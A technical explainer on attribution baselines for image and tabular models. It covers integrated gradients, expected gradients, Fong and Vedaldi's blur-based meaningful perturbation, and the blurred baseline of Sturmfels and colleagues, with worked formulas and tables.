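# Blurred and Gaussian-noise baselines for image and tabular attribution

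## What an attribution baseline is

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to the output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the columns of one row in a table or the readings in a time series. Many attribution methods compute these scores by comparing the input with a baseline, a second input that represents missing information, such as a black image. Two other common baselines are made from the input itself. A blurred baseline replaces each feature with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and a Gaussian-noise baseline adds random Gaussian noise to every feature.

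Take a model that predicts the monthly rent of a flat in euros from its floor area $x_1$ (in square metres) and its distance from the city centre $x_2$ (in kilometres):

$$f(x) = 300 + 12\,x_1 - 40\,x_2$$

The model predicts a rent of 700 euros for a flat of 50 square metres, 5 kilometres out. How much of this comes from the floor area depends on which flat we compare it with, so both of the following answers are correct. Compared with an unrealistic flat with no area, the floor area adds 12 × 50 = 600 euros. If we use a flat of 60 square metres instead, the floor area lowers the rent by 120 euros.

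### Why a score needs a reference

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain the need for a baseline by how people ordinarily assign blame. When people blame a cause for an outcome, they have some idea of what would have happened without it.

Removing a feature from a model also poses a technical problem. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that most models are functions of a complete set of features. The rent formula, for example, has no value if $x_2$ is left blank. Removing a feature therefore requires a convention, and the 26 explanation methods compared in the paper use various ones. Some set the feature to zero or to a default such as grey, and others draw replacement values from data. A few train a separate model for each set of features they need, which avoids replacement values but means using other models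 to explain the original.

They also list blurring, but note that it doesn't strictly remove a feature. The output should no longer depend on a removed feature's value, but a blurred image still depends on the pixels the blur was supposed to remove.

Missingness is the usual term for what it means for a feature to be absent, given a particular model and kind of data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) contrasts it with absence in cooperative game theory, the source of much of the mathematics of attribution. A player in a game is either in a coalition or out of it, but a pixel has no equivalent way of being absent. Setting a feature to zero doesn't always represent absence, as *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) shows with a small example. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, zero is black and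 may pass for missing information, but in a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is one of the categories.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Measuring a feature's importance by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that feature, is simpler because it needs no baseline, but it can assign zero importance to a feature that determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the output even though it is the model's only feature.

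Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), collects the gradient all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the distance feature $i$ moves. In the one-variable network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the network's output. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

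The scores have a property called completeness. They add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Along the line, the output depends only on $\alpha$, so we can write it as $g(\alpha)$. Its derivative $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the slope for feature $i$. Integrating that sum from 0 to 1 gives the total of the IG scores, so this total equals $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. Completeness is also a useful numerical check, because a computed total far from $f(x) - f(x')$ means the integral was approximated with too few steps.

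For a linear model the slope is the same everywhere. It is the weight $w_i$, so the integral drops out:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Here is the flat from the beginning (50 square metres, 5 kilometres, 700 euros) against three baselines.

| Baseline flat | Predicted rent of baseline | Score of floor area | Score of distance | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m², 0 km | 300 | +600 | −200 | +400 |
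| 60 m², 3 km | 900 | −120 | −80 | −200 |
| 50 m², 3 km | 780 | 0 | −80 | −80 |

Every row satisfies completeness, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them. The floor area's contribution goes from the largest positive one to a negative one and then to zero, even though the model and the flat stay the same.

When features interact, the baseline also changes each feature's share of the attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of the product $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). The total attribution is 1 from either of two baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 0). From (0, 0), both features rise together and get 1/2 each. From (1, 0), only the second feature changes, and it gets the full 1.

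It is less clear how much the choice of baseline matters for a real image network. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier. Replacing an all-zero baseline with the mean value of each colour channel raised the score on DiffID, a test of attribution quality on which higher is better, from 0.156 to 0.272. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines and found effects that varied with the network and followed no general pattern; constant baselines stayed within 8.4% on two measures of how well the attribution scores locate the object. The two papers test different attribution methods with different measures, so their results can both be right, but a large effect in one setting does not reliably predict the effect in another.

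### The blind spot of constant baselines

The third row of the rent table contains a zero because that feature equals its baseline value. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ multiplies the integral for every model, so any feature that equals its baseline scores zero, however strongly the output depends on it.

With a black baseline, black pixels get no score. In an example from Sturmfels and colleagues, a network correctly labels a photograph "killer whale", but IG leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. They also imagine a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a blood sugar of 0, blood sugar gets a score of 0 against an all-zero baseline, although that level would be fatal.

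This may not be a fault in the method. Sarpong and Commey list a standard axiom of attribution that requires a score of zero wherever $x_i = x'_i$, and Sturmfels and colleagues accept the reasoning that an explanation shouldn't highlight missing features. The problem arises when the value chosen to represent "missing" also has another meaning, as black does in a picture of a whale. Medical scans can have the same problem, since standard baselines may coincide with the intensity values of diseased tissue (*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, 2025).

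Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as dividing up the prediction itself. They also want the baseline to be completely free of signal, because a low output isn't enough. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero, but using that picture as the baseline for an elephant photograph would leave traces of it in the attributions. For images, they accept either a black image or an image of pure noise.

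*On the notion of missingness* objects that such inputs are far from the data the model was trained on. A black scan contains no disease, but it isn't a scan of a healthy patient either, and black, blurred and noisy images are all unlike real medical data. The model's behavior on such an input, and along the straight line leading away from it, may have little to do with its behavior on real scans. It is reasonable to want a baseline to contain no signal and to be a plausible input, but a single baseline often can't meet both requirements.

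### Averaging over many baselines

If no single value is safe, one can use many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define expected gradients as integrated gradients averaged over baselines drawn from a distribution $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

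Each term of the average uses one baseline $x'$ and one random position $\alpha$ on the line from that baseline to the input. Erion and colleagues draw the baselines from the training data, so a black pixel can get a nonzero score from baselines in which that pixel is grey or white. The scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the *average* output over the baselines.

The rent model shows a limit to this. For a linear model, the formula reduces to $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the mean of $D$, so a flat of exactly average size still gets zero attribution for floor area. The blind spot is now at the average value instead of an arbitrary one, which is arguably the right place for it, since "nothing unusual about the floor area" is a fair reading of the zero. A nonlinear model need not behave this way, because the slopes differ from one baseline to the next and the positive and negative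 terms need not cancel.

Erion and colleagues present expected gradients as removing the need to choose a baseline, which IG requires. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether it only postpones the problem, since someone still has to choose the distribution $D$. Sturmfels and colleagues seem right, though choosing a distribution can be easier than choosing a single point when the field supplies a natural distribution. *FRInGe* (2026) cites an example from particle physics, where Bardhan and colleagues got more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events than by using a baseline of zeros.

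### Static, dynamic, deterministic, stochastic

Haug and colleagues sort baselines by two properties. A baseline method is *static* if it returns the same baseline for every input and *dynamic* if the baseline can differ from one input to another. It is *deterministic* if two runs on the same input return the same baseline with probability 1, and otherwise *stochastic*. Applied to some common baselines, the definitions give this:

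| Baseline | Across inputs | Across runs |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, such as a black image | static | deterministic |
| The valid input farthest from $x$ | dynamic | deterministic |
| The input after a blur | dynamic | deterministic |
| The input plus Gaussian noise | dynamic | stochastic |
| The average of a random sample of training data | static | stochastic |

Blur, as Haug and colleagues define it, applies a fixed filter, so the same input always gives the same result. The entry for blur therefore doesn't follow them in calling it stochastic. They may have used that label because, in their experiment on tabular data, they blurred each row under many random orderings of its columns.

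With a stochastic baseline, scores from a single run can depend partly on the random draw, which is a reason to average over several runs. A dynamic baseline gives each input its own point of comparison, so scores for different inputs are not directly comparable. For example, if each flat had its own baseline flat, a floor-area score of +100 for one and +50 for another would not show that area matters more to the first flat's rent.

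### Two senses of neighbourhood

Blur and noise both yield a dynamic baseline that starts from the input, but the input's "neighbourhood" means something different in each case.

Blur averages across features, mixing each one with its neighbours, so it needs a rule for which features are neighbours, here called feature adjacency. Images have one in the pixel grid, and time series have one in the order of the readings. Tables often have none, as Haug and colleagues note. Blurring the row for the flat would average 50 square metres with 5 kilometres, and the result would have no unit.

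Noise changes each feature's value slightly, independently of the other features, so a floor area of 50 square metres might become 48.7 or 51.2. This makes sense only if inputs with numerically close values are actually similar. The set of inputs numerically close to $x$ is its value neighbourhood. Floor area meets this condition, but the column of category codes from 0 to 3 doesn't. Noise could turn a 1 into a 1.4, which isn't a category, and category 1 isn't necessarily more similar to category 2 than to category 3.

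A change to the data can affect blurring without affecting Gaussian noise, or the reverse. If we shuffle the pixels of a photograph, a blur mixes pixels from unrelated regions, such as sky and whale, but independent noise of equal strength on every pixel has the same distribution as before. If we instead rescale the pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, the blurred image is the same picture on the new scale, but noise with a standard deviation of 20, which was faint on the old scale, now hides the image.

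The two operations therefore need separate symbols for their strength, although Sturmfels and colleagues write σ for both. Here the blur width $s$ is the standard deviation of the blur's weights, measured in positions (pixels, columns or time steps). The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise, measured in the units of the feature's value. For example, $s = 3$ means three pixels when blurring a photograph, while $\sigma = 3$ means three square metres when adding noise to the floor area of a flat.

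## Blur as a way to delete image regions (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017)

The use of blur to represent missing information goes back to meaningful perturbation, a method for explaining image classifiers that Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2017. The method searches an image for a small region whose deletion sharply lowers the classifier's score for a class. If blurring a dog's face removes most of the score for "dog", while blurring the lawn behind it barely changes it, the classifier was relying on the face.

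The method returns an image region, so completeness doesn't apply. Covert and colleagues classify it as a method that removes features by blurring and returns a subset of them, whereas integrated gradients returns a score for each feature.

### Three ways to delete a pixel

Deletion works through a mask $m$, which gives each pixel $u$ a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). The 2017 method has three versions of what happens to a deleted pixel:

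- Constant: the pixel becomes $m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu$, where $\mu$ is an average colour.
- Noise: the pixel becomes $m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\eta(u)$, where $\eta(u)$ is an independent Gaussian draw for each pixel.
- Blur: the pixel becomes a Gaussian-weighted average of the pixels around it, with a blur width of at most $s_0 = 10$ pixels.

An intermediate mask value mixes the pixel with its replacement if the replacement is a constant or noise, but sets the width of the blur at that pixel if the method uses blur. The noise version replaces the original colour completely at $m(u) = 0$, whereas the Gaussian-noise baseline defined earlier adds noise to that colour.

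Fong and Vedaldi wanted deletions that look like something a camera could produce. Part of a photograph may well be out of focus, but a flat grey rectangle with sharp edges is rare, and the rectangle itself may partly cause the change in a classifier's output. The risk grows when an algorithm chooses the deletion, because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with a faint pattern that people can't see but that changes the predicted class. According to Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, an unrestricted search for changes with a large effect usually ends in patterns of this kind. Such a pattern lowers the score without removing the evidence for the class.

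### How the method finds the mask

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, give the objective for several classes at once. For a single class $c$ it reduces to

$$\min_{m}\ \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);\,m))\big]$$

where $\Phi$ applies the deletion and $f_c$ is the classifier's score for the class. The first term penalises every deleted pixel, which keeps the region small. The second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, which keeps the region smooth. The third is the score after deletion, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the photograph, so that a mask gains little from a pattern that works at only one exact alignment. An optimiser then adjusts the mask values to lower the total.

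The default mask for GoogLeNet, the classifier in most of the experiments, has only 28 × 28 values. The program enlarges and smooths it to fit a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so the mask is too coarse to trace an adversarial pattern pixel by pixel. The search starts from the smallest disc in the centre of the photograph that suppresses the score by at least 99%. The disc has a soft edge because a hard one might trigger artifacts.

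Fong and Vedaldi also tried the reverse, searching for a small region that preserves the score. They judged the deletion maps to be better. They suggest this is because there is always some evidence for the class to delete, but in a difficult photograph the score may start so low that a mask can hardly raise it without introducing artifacts.

### The printed blur formula

The blur formula in Fong and Vedaldi (2017) appears to invert the mask. It sets the blur width at pixel $u$ to $s_0\,m(u)$, so it blurs pixels most where $m = 1$ and leaves them sharp where $m = 0$. The constant and noise versions instead keep the pixel where $m = 1$.

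Taken literally, the formula would also ruin the search. A mask of ones everywhere would blur the whole photograph at no cost, since both penalties would be zero, and the score would collapse. The method would then return the same useless mask for nearly every photograph, which is not what it did in the experiments. Fong and Vedaldi also describe mask values near 0 as the places where deletion occurs. The width they meant must be

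$$s(u) = s_0\,\big(1 - m(u)\big)$$

and this is the form that Fong and colleagues print in 2019.

### What the experiments found

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the masks depend on the kind of deletion used to find them. They turned the masks into simple cut-out shapes and used these to delete regions of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a constant, with noise and with blur. GoogLeNet's score fell quickly in all three cases, so the masks don't seem to depend on a peculiarity of blur, though the result also gives little reason to prefer blur once the region is known.

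Another experiment drew a box around the region that each explanation method highlighted, blurred the box and measured the score. The score of the completely blurred photograph counted as full suppression, so that photograph served as a reference point, much like a baseline. On average, meaningful perturbation needed the smallest boxes to suppress the score by 80, 90, 95 or 99%. It had an advantage because it optimises for blurring, which most of its competitors don't use.

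The most direct comparison of blur with a constant colour comes from the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map lies on the right object. Both versions used occlusion, which slides a patch across the image and records how far the score falls. On about 20,000 images of everyday scenes from the COCO collection, occlusion hit the object 44.5% of the time with an average-colour patch and 45.4% with blur. Fong and Vedaldi read this as support for blur, but the support is weak because the gain is under one percentage point and blur wasn't the only change. They describe the average-colour patches as squares with hard edges and the blurred ones as discs with soft edges.

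The optimised masks did worse on this test, at 37.5%. They often failed on small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the two penalties on the mask. They did better at locating the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Boxes drawn from the masks were wrong for 43 to 44% of the photographs, depending on the thresholding method, against 49 to 51% for occlusion with a constant.

Fong and Vedaldi also used the masks to study which parts of an image classifiers rely on. In 3,558 photographs of 76 kinds of animal, the masks marked eyes as more important than feet for every kind, by a wide margin for tigers and almost none for bison. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask picked out the spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Deleting each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training photographs for this class appear to contain more spoons than jars.

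Fong and Vedaldi also applied the method to adversarial examples. When they blurred the region the mask selected, the top prediction returned to the clean photograph's label for 40.6% of 5,000 images. This is plausible if the adversarial patterns were fine-grained, since a blur removes fine detail first.

### The 2019 revision

Fong and colleagues later criticised the 2017 objective for adding together a score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Their revised method, extremal perturbations, fixes the area of the mask in advance, for example at 10% of the image, and finds the region of that size that keeps the score highest when everything else is blurred. It repeats this for several areas and reports the smallest region that reaches a chosen score, usually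 that of the intact photograph.

For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image sharp and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole image. Blurring can therefore remove evidence against a class as well as evidence for it. Larger sharp regions usually gave higher scores, though. In 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the sharp area grew, for areas below the reported one.

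The revision also changed the shape of the masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, compare the two methods on 60 photographs. The 2017 masks always formed one connected region, even when a photograph showed several objects of the same class, and sometimes missed the object completely. The new masks could pick out separate objects. The comparison used a different classifier for each method, so some of the difference may come from the classifiers.

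### Building a Gaussian blur

In a Gaussian blur, a pixel at distance $d$ from the one being replaced gets the raw weight

$$g(d) = e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}$$

As an example, we can blur a row of six grey pixels with the values 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, using $s = 1$. The raw weights at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.607 and 0.135. The weight at distance 3 is only 0.011, so we can limit the kernel (the list of weights) to a radius of 2.

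The five weights, two on each side and one in the middle, add up to 2.484. Dividing by this sum gives 0.403 for the pixel itself, 0.244 for each direct neighbour and 0.054 for each pixel two steps away. These weights sum to 1, apart from rounding, so a row of equal pixels stays as it was. The third pixel in the example has two dark neighbours on its left and two bright ones on its right:

$$(0.054 + 0.244 + 0.403)\times 10 + (0.244 + 0.054)\times 90 \approx 34$$

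If we extend the row by repeating its end pixels, the blurred row is 10, 14, 34, 66, 86, 90, with a gradual increase in place of the sharp edge in the middle.

Programs differ in where they cut off the kernel. The default in MathWorks' image software gives the radius of 2 used here, while Facebook's *Source code for torchray.utils*, part of the software released with the 2019 method, goes out to $4s$. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (Kang, Jung and Lee, 2019) uses a nominal width of 5 pixels but a kernel only 11 pixels across, which cuts off the curve at a distance of one $s$. The remaining weights have a standard deviation of about 2.9 pixels, so the blur is much weaker than the stated width suggests.

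For a two-dimensional image, the program can blur every column and then every row of the result. This works because the Gaussian weight for a step of $a$ pixels across and $b$ pixels down is a product of two one-dimensional weights:

$$e^{-(a^2+b^2)/(2s^2)} = e^{-a^2/(2s^2)}\,e^{-b^2/(2s^2)}$$

At $s = 10$ with a radius of 40, the two passes take 162 multiplications per pixel instead of 6,561. The program also blurs each colour channel separately, averaging red values only with red and blue only with blue, so all the numbers in an average measure the same thing.

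At the border, part of the kernel hangs over the edge of the image, and the program needs a rule for the missing pixels. The rule affects the result near the edge and, for a very wide blur, everywhere:

| What the blur uses beyond the border | Last pixel of the example row (originally 90) | What a photograph tends to as $s$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 63 | zero everywhere |
| Nothing, with the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 90 | its mean colour |
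| A mirror image of the photograph | 90 | its mean colour, almost exactly |
| Copies of the nearest edge pixel | 90 | the average of its four corner pixels |
| The opposite side of the photograph | 66 | its mean colour |

At the image's borders, Fong and colleagues rescale the weights in their formula, while PyTorch's *gaussian_blur* mirrors the image. The released code for the 2019 method, Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, departs from the published formula. It doesn't choose a border rule, so the blur pads the image with zeros by default. If zero means black, this darkens the edges of the photograph, and an extremely wide blur would turn it into the black baseline. If the pixel values were first shifted so that zero is an average colour, the edges move towards that colour instead.

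### Where the order of the pixels enters

Every blurred pixel is a weighted sum of the original ones, so we can write the whole operation as a matrix. If $x$ lists the values of one colour channel and $b$ lists the blurred values, then

$$b = Wx, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)^2/(2s^2)}}{\sum_k e^{-d(i,k)^2/(2s^2)}}$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$, and the denominator rescales the weights at the border. No program stores $W$ for a real photograph, since 224 × 224 pixels would need about 2.5 billion entries. The entries depend only on $s$ and the distances between positions, not on the pixel values.

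A bilateral blur, however, also gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour, which preserves strong edges, according to *Blurring* in the documentation for the image-processing library Kornia. Its weights depend on the image, so it can't be written as a single matrix.

For the Gaussian blur, the positions have to mean something. Suppose we rearrange the six pixels of the example to 10, 90, 10, 90, 10, 90 and run the same code with the same border rule:

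| Row | After blurring with $s = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 | 10, 14, 34, 66, 86, 90 |
| 10, 90, 10, 90, 10, 90 | 30, 47, 49, 51, 53, 70 |

Both rows contain the same values, but the blur keeps most of the contrast in the original row and removes nearly all of it from the middle of the rearranged one. Putting the blurred pixels back in their old places doesn't restore the lost contrast. If a matrix $P$ shuffles the row, then shuffling, blurring and unshuffling gives $P^\top W P\,x$. This equals $Wx$ for every $x$ only if the shuffle leaves all the distances between pixels unchanged, as reversing the row does.

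The code computes distances from positions in the array, so it will blur the columns of a table without warning, even when their order is arbitrary.

### What survives a blur

A blur weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones, and for a Gaussian there is an exact formula. Take a pattern of light and dark stripes, $\cos(\omega u)$, where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the period, the distance in pixels from one light stripe to the next. The blurred value at $u$ is the average of $\cos(\omega(u - v))$ over all offsets $v$, weighted by the Gaussian. We can expand the cosine:

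$$\cos(\omega(u-v)) = \cos(\omega u)\cos(\omega v) + \sin(\omega u)\sin(\omega v)$$

The sine term averages to zero, because the weights are the same on both sides of $u$ and the sine has opposite signs there. What remains is the original pattern times the average of $\cos(\omega v)$, which for a Gaussian is

$$H(\omega) = e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$$

The stripes therefore keep their period and position and lose only contrast. The formula assumes a smooth kernel of unlimited length, but the five weights in the example give nearly the same result. For stripes with a period of 4 pixels, the weights leave 29.4% of the contrast, and the formula gives 29.1%.

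At the 2017 maximum of $s = 10$, the formula gives these values:

| Period of the pattern | Contrast that remains |
|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.7% |
| 50 pixels | 45% |
| 100 pixels | 82% |
| 224 pixels (the full width of the photograph) | 96% |

Fur, lettering and other fine textures disappear at this width, but large shapes remain. A black whale against pale ice would still be a dark shape in a pale field. Tests from 2025 and 2026 address whether a classifier can use what is left. In principle, one could undo the blur with unlimited numerical precision, because $H(\omega)$ is never exactly zero.

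Kang and colleagues credit their masking operator to the 2017 method, but theirs mixes the sharp photograph with one fully blurred copy, while the 2017 operator varies the blur width. The two give the same result where a pixel is fully kept or fully deleted, but differ in between. With a mask value of 0.5 across a whole region and a maximum width of 10 pixels, the 2017 operator blurs with $s = 5$, which leaves less than 1% of the contrast in a pattern with a 10-pixel period. Mixing leaves half the contrast, so the detail is fainter but still sharp.

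Facebook's released code for the 2019 method does some of both. To save time, it prepares eight versions of the photograph, with blur widths from 0 to 20 pixels by default, and mixes the two nearest versions where the mask value corresponds to a width in between.

As $s$ grows, $H(\omega)$ goes to zero for every pattern except the one with $\omega = 0$, where it is always 1. That pattern is constant and equal to the image's mean colour, so a very wide blur turns the photograph into a uniform field of that colour, provided that the border rule preserves the mean. The matrix gives the same result, since all the distances become small compared with $s$ and the weights in each row of $W$ become equal. The blur version of deletion therefore approaches the constant version as the width increases, and $s$ determines how much of the photograph's layout remains.

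Blur is deterministic because $s$ and the border rule fix $W$, but the resulting explanation can still vary. Fong and Vedaldi's search shifts the photograph at random. Kang and colleagues used a similar objective to look for regions that lower a class score, and got a different mask on each run. They suspect this happens because the score for one class can rise when the scores for other classes fall, so the search can succeed in several ways.

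## The blurred image as a baseline for integrated gradients (2020)

Fong and Vedaldi blurred one region of a photograph and measured how far a class score fell. Three years later, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee blurred the whole photograph and used the result as the baseline for integrated gradients. If $W$ is the blur matrix from the previous section, the baseline is $x' = Wx$, and each pixel gets a score for the change from its blurred value to its original value.

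Sturmfels and colleagues wanted a baseline that avoided the problem with a constant colour, which can't give importance to pixels of that same colour. They considered the valid image farthest from the photograph, which differs from it at every pixel. But that image is close to a high-contrast negative, so it still contains too much information about the photograph to represent missing information. A blurred copy seemed better because people intuitively understand blur as a loss of information. Sturmfels and colleagues credit the idea to Fong and Vedaldi, and mention that the paper on DeepLIFT, an earlier attribution method, had also discussed a blurred copy as a reference.

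The blurred baseline helps with the killer whale because black pixels close to the ice have a grey baseline value, so they can now get a nonzero score.

By completeness, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(Wx)$. Suppose a network gives "killer whale" a probability of 0.95 for the photograph and 0.30 for the blurred copy. The scores then add up to 0.65, and leave out the 0.30 that the coarse shapes left after blurring are enough to produce.

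### The bias towards edges

Sturmfels and colleagues point out a drawback of their own baseline. A pixel that resembles its neighbours may get less importance than one that differs from them, since its baseline value is an average of those neighbours. We can work this out with the kernel for $s = 1$ and a row of six pixels that steps from 0 to 1, again repeating the end pixels beyond the border:

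| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred baseline $x'$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Difference $x - x'$ | 0 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |

The first bright pixel differs from its baseline by 0.30, the second by 0.05 and the third not at all. In a longer row, every bright pixel further in would also match its baseline. For a linear model, integrated gradients gives each pixel a score of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so the interior of a uniform object gets no credit, whatever its weights. The same is true for a nonlinear network.

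For a model that adds up the six values, a black baseline gives each bright pixel a score of 1, for a total of 3. With the blurred baseline, the scores are the differences in the last row, which add up to 0. Completeness still holds, because this blur doesn't change the total brightness, so the model outputs 3 for both images. The explanation of a model that measures only total brightness is then a pair of lines on either side of an edge. Sturmfels and colleagues plot absolute values, so on their maps the dark pixel with −0.30 would look as important as the bright one with 0.30.

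*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes the distance between input and baseline as a weight on the accumulated gradients. With a blurred baseline, this weight is the difference between the photograph and its blurred copy, which is an edge map that doesn't depend on the model. The gradients can strengthen or weaken parts of this map, but a pixel that is identical in both images gets zero attribution regardless of its gradients.

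How far the bias reaches depends on the object's size relative to $s$. The next table gives the difference for a bright stripe on a dark background with $s = 20$, the width that Sturmfels and colleagues used. At the centre of the stripe, the difference equals the share of the kernel that falls outside the stripe.

| Width of the stripe | Difference just inside the edge | Difference at the centre |
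|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 40 pixels | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 80 pixels | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 160 pixels | 0.50 | less than 0.001 |

The difference between the image and its blurred baseline is almost uniform across the thin stripe. In the 80-pixel stripe, the difference is eleven times as large at the edge as at the centre, so a network with the same gradient at every pixel would appear to rely mainly on the outline.

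A wider blur evens this out, but a very wide blur is nearly a constant baseline, so pixels close to the photograph's mean colour get almost no attribution. Widths in between can have some of both problems.

An edge-like map can also look convincing without showing what the network relies on. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a network that classifies handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy. In its training images, the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relies heavily on it. A smoothed edge detector, which doesn't use the network, outlines the digit, as a person would expect an attribution map to do. Expected gradients with training images as baselines highlights the corner.

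The blurred baseline would fail on one of these digits, the 0, whose corner has brightness 0, the same as the background. Unless the blur is wide enough to carry part of the digit into the corner, the corner's blurred value is also 0, so it gets no score even though its blackness encodes "zero".

### The ablation experiment

Because attribution maps can mislead viewers, Sturmfels and colleagues also ran ablation tests. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception V4, a convolutional network, classified correctly, and scored the pixels using each of their baselines. They then replaced the highest-ranked pixels and recorded how much of the network's original output for the true class remained. A faster drop indicates a better ranking. A random ranking served as the control.

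The blur width was 20 pixels for both the baseline and the tests that replaced pixels with blurred ones. The Gaussian-noise baseline, which the next section covers, had a noise level of 1. Each method used 500 samples.

The tests came in four versions. They replaced either the top $k$ pixels one by one or a whole box around the map's centre of mass, using either a mean value or each pixel's blurred value. The box accounts for correlation between pixels, since the value of a single removed pixel can be roughly inferred from its neighbours.

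On the top-$k$ tests, baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform random noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well, and it matched those two when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. On the centre-of-mass tests, all the baselines scored about the same, only slightly better than random. Sturmfels and colleagues suspect this is because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph, where a random map's centre of mass also lies.

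### Why blur does well on a blur test

Sturmfels and colleagues noticed that the blurred baseline did especially well when the test also used blur. They wondered whether the uniform-noise baseline would benefit similarly from a test that used noise, but left this for future work.

For a linear model, replacing pixel $i$ with its blurred value lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is the pixel's IG score against the blurred baseline. Replacing the $k$ highest-scoring pixels therefore causes the largest possible drop in output for any $k$. The same argument works for any baseline, as long as the test replaces pixels with that baseline's values.

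Suppose the model gives the six pixels of the earlier row the weights 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, so that the innermost bright pixel matters most. The blurred baseline ranks pixel 4 first, with a score of 0.30. The black baseline ranks pixel 6 first, with a score of 3. If the test replaces only the top pixel, the output falls by these amounts:

| Replacement value | Fall with the blurred baseline's choice (pixel 4) | Fall with the black baseline's choice (pixel 6) |
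|---|---|---|
| The pixel's blurred value | 0.30 | 0 |
| Black | 1 | 3 |
| The mean of the row (0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each baseline scores best on the test that uses its own replacement values, though the model is the same throughout. The guarantee doesn't hold for a nonlinear network like Inception V4, but multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$ still tends to raise the ranking of pixels that a blur changes a lot. The blurred baseline's good result on the blur test is therefore weak evidence in its favour. Its result with mean replacement is more informative, and was good but not the best.

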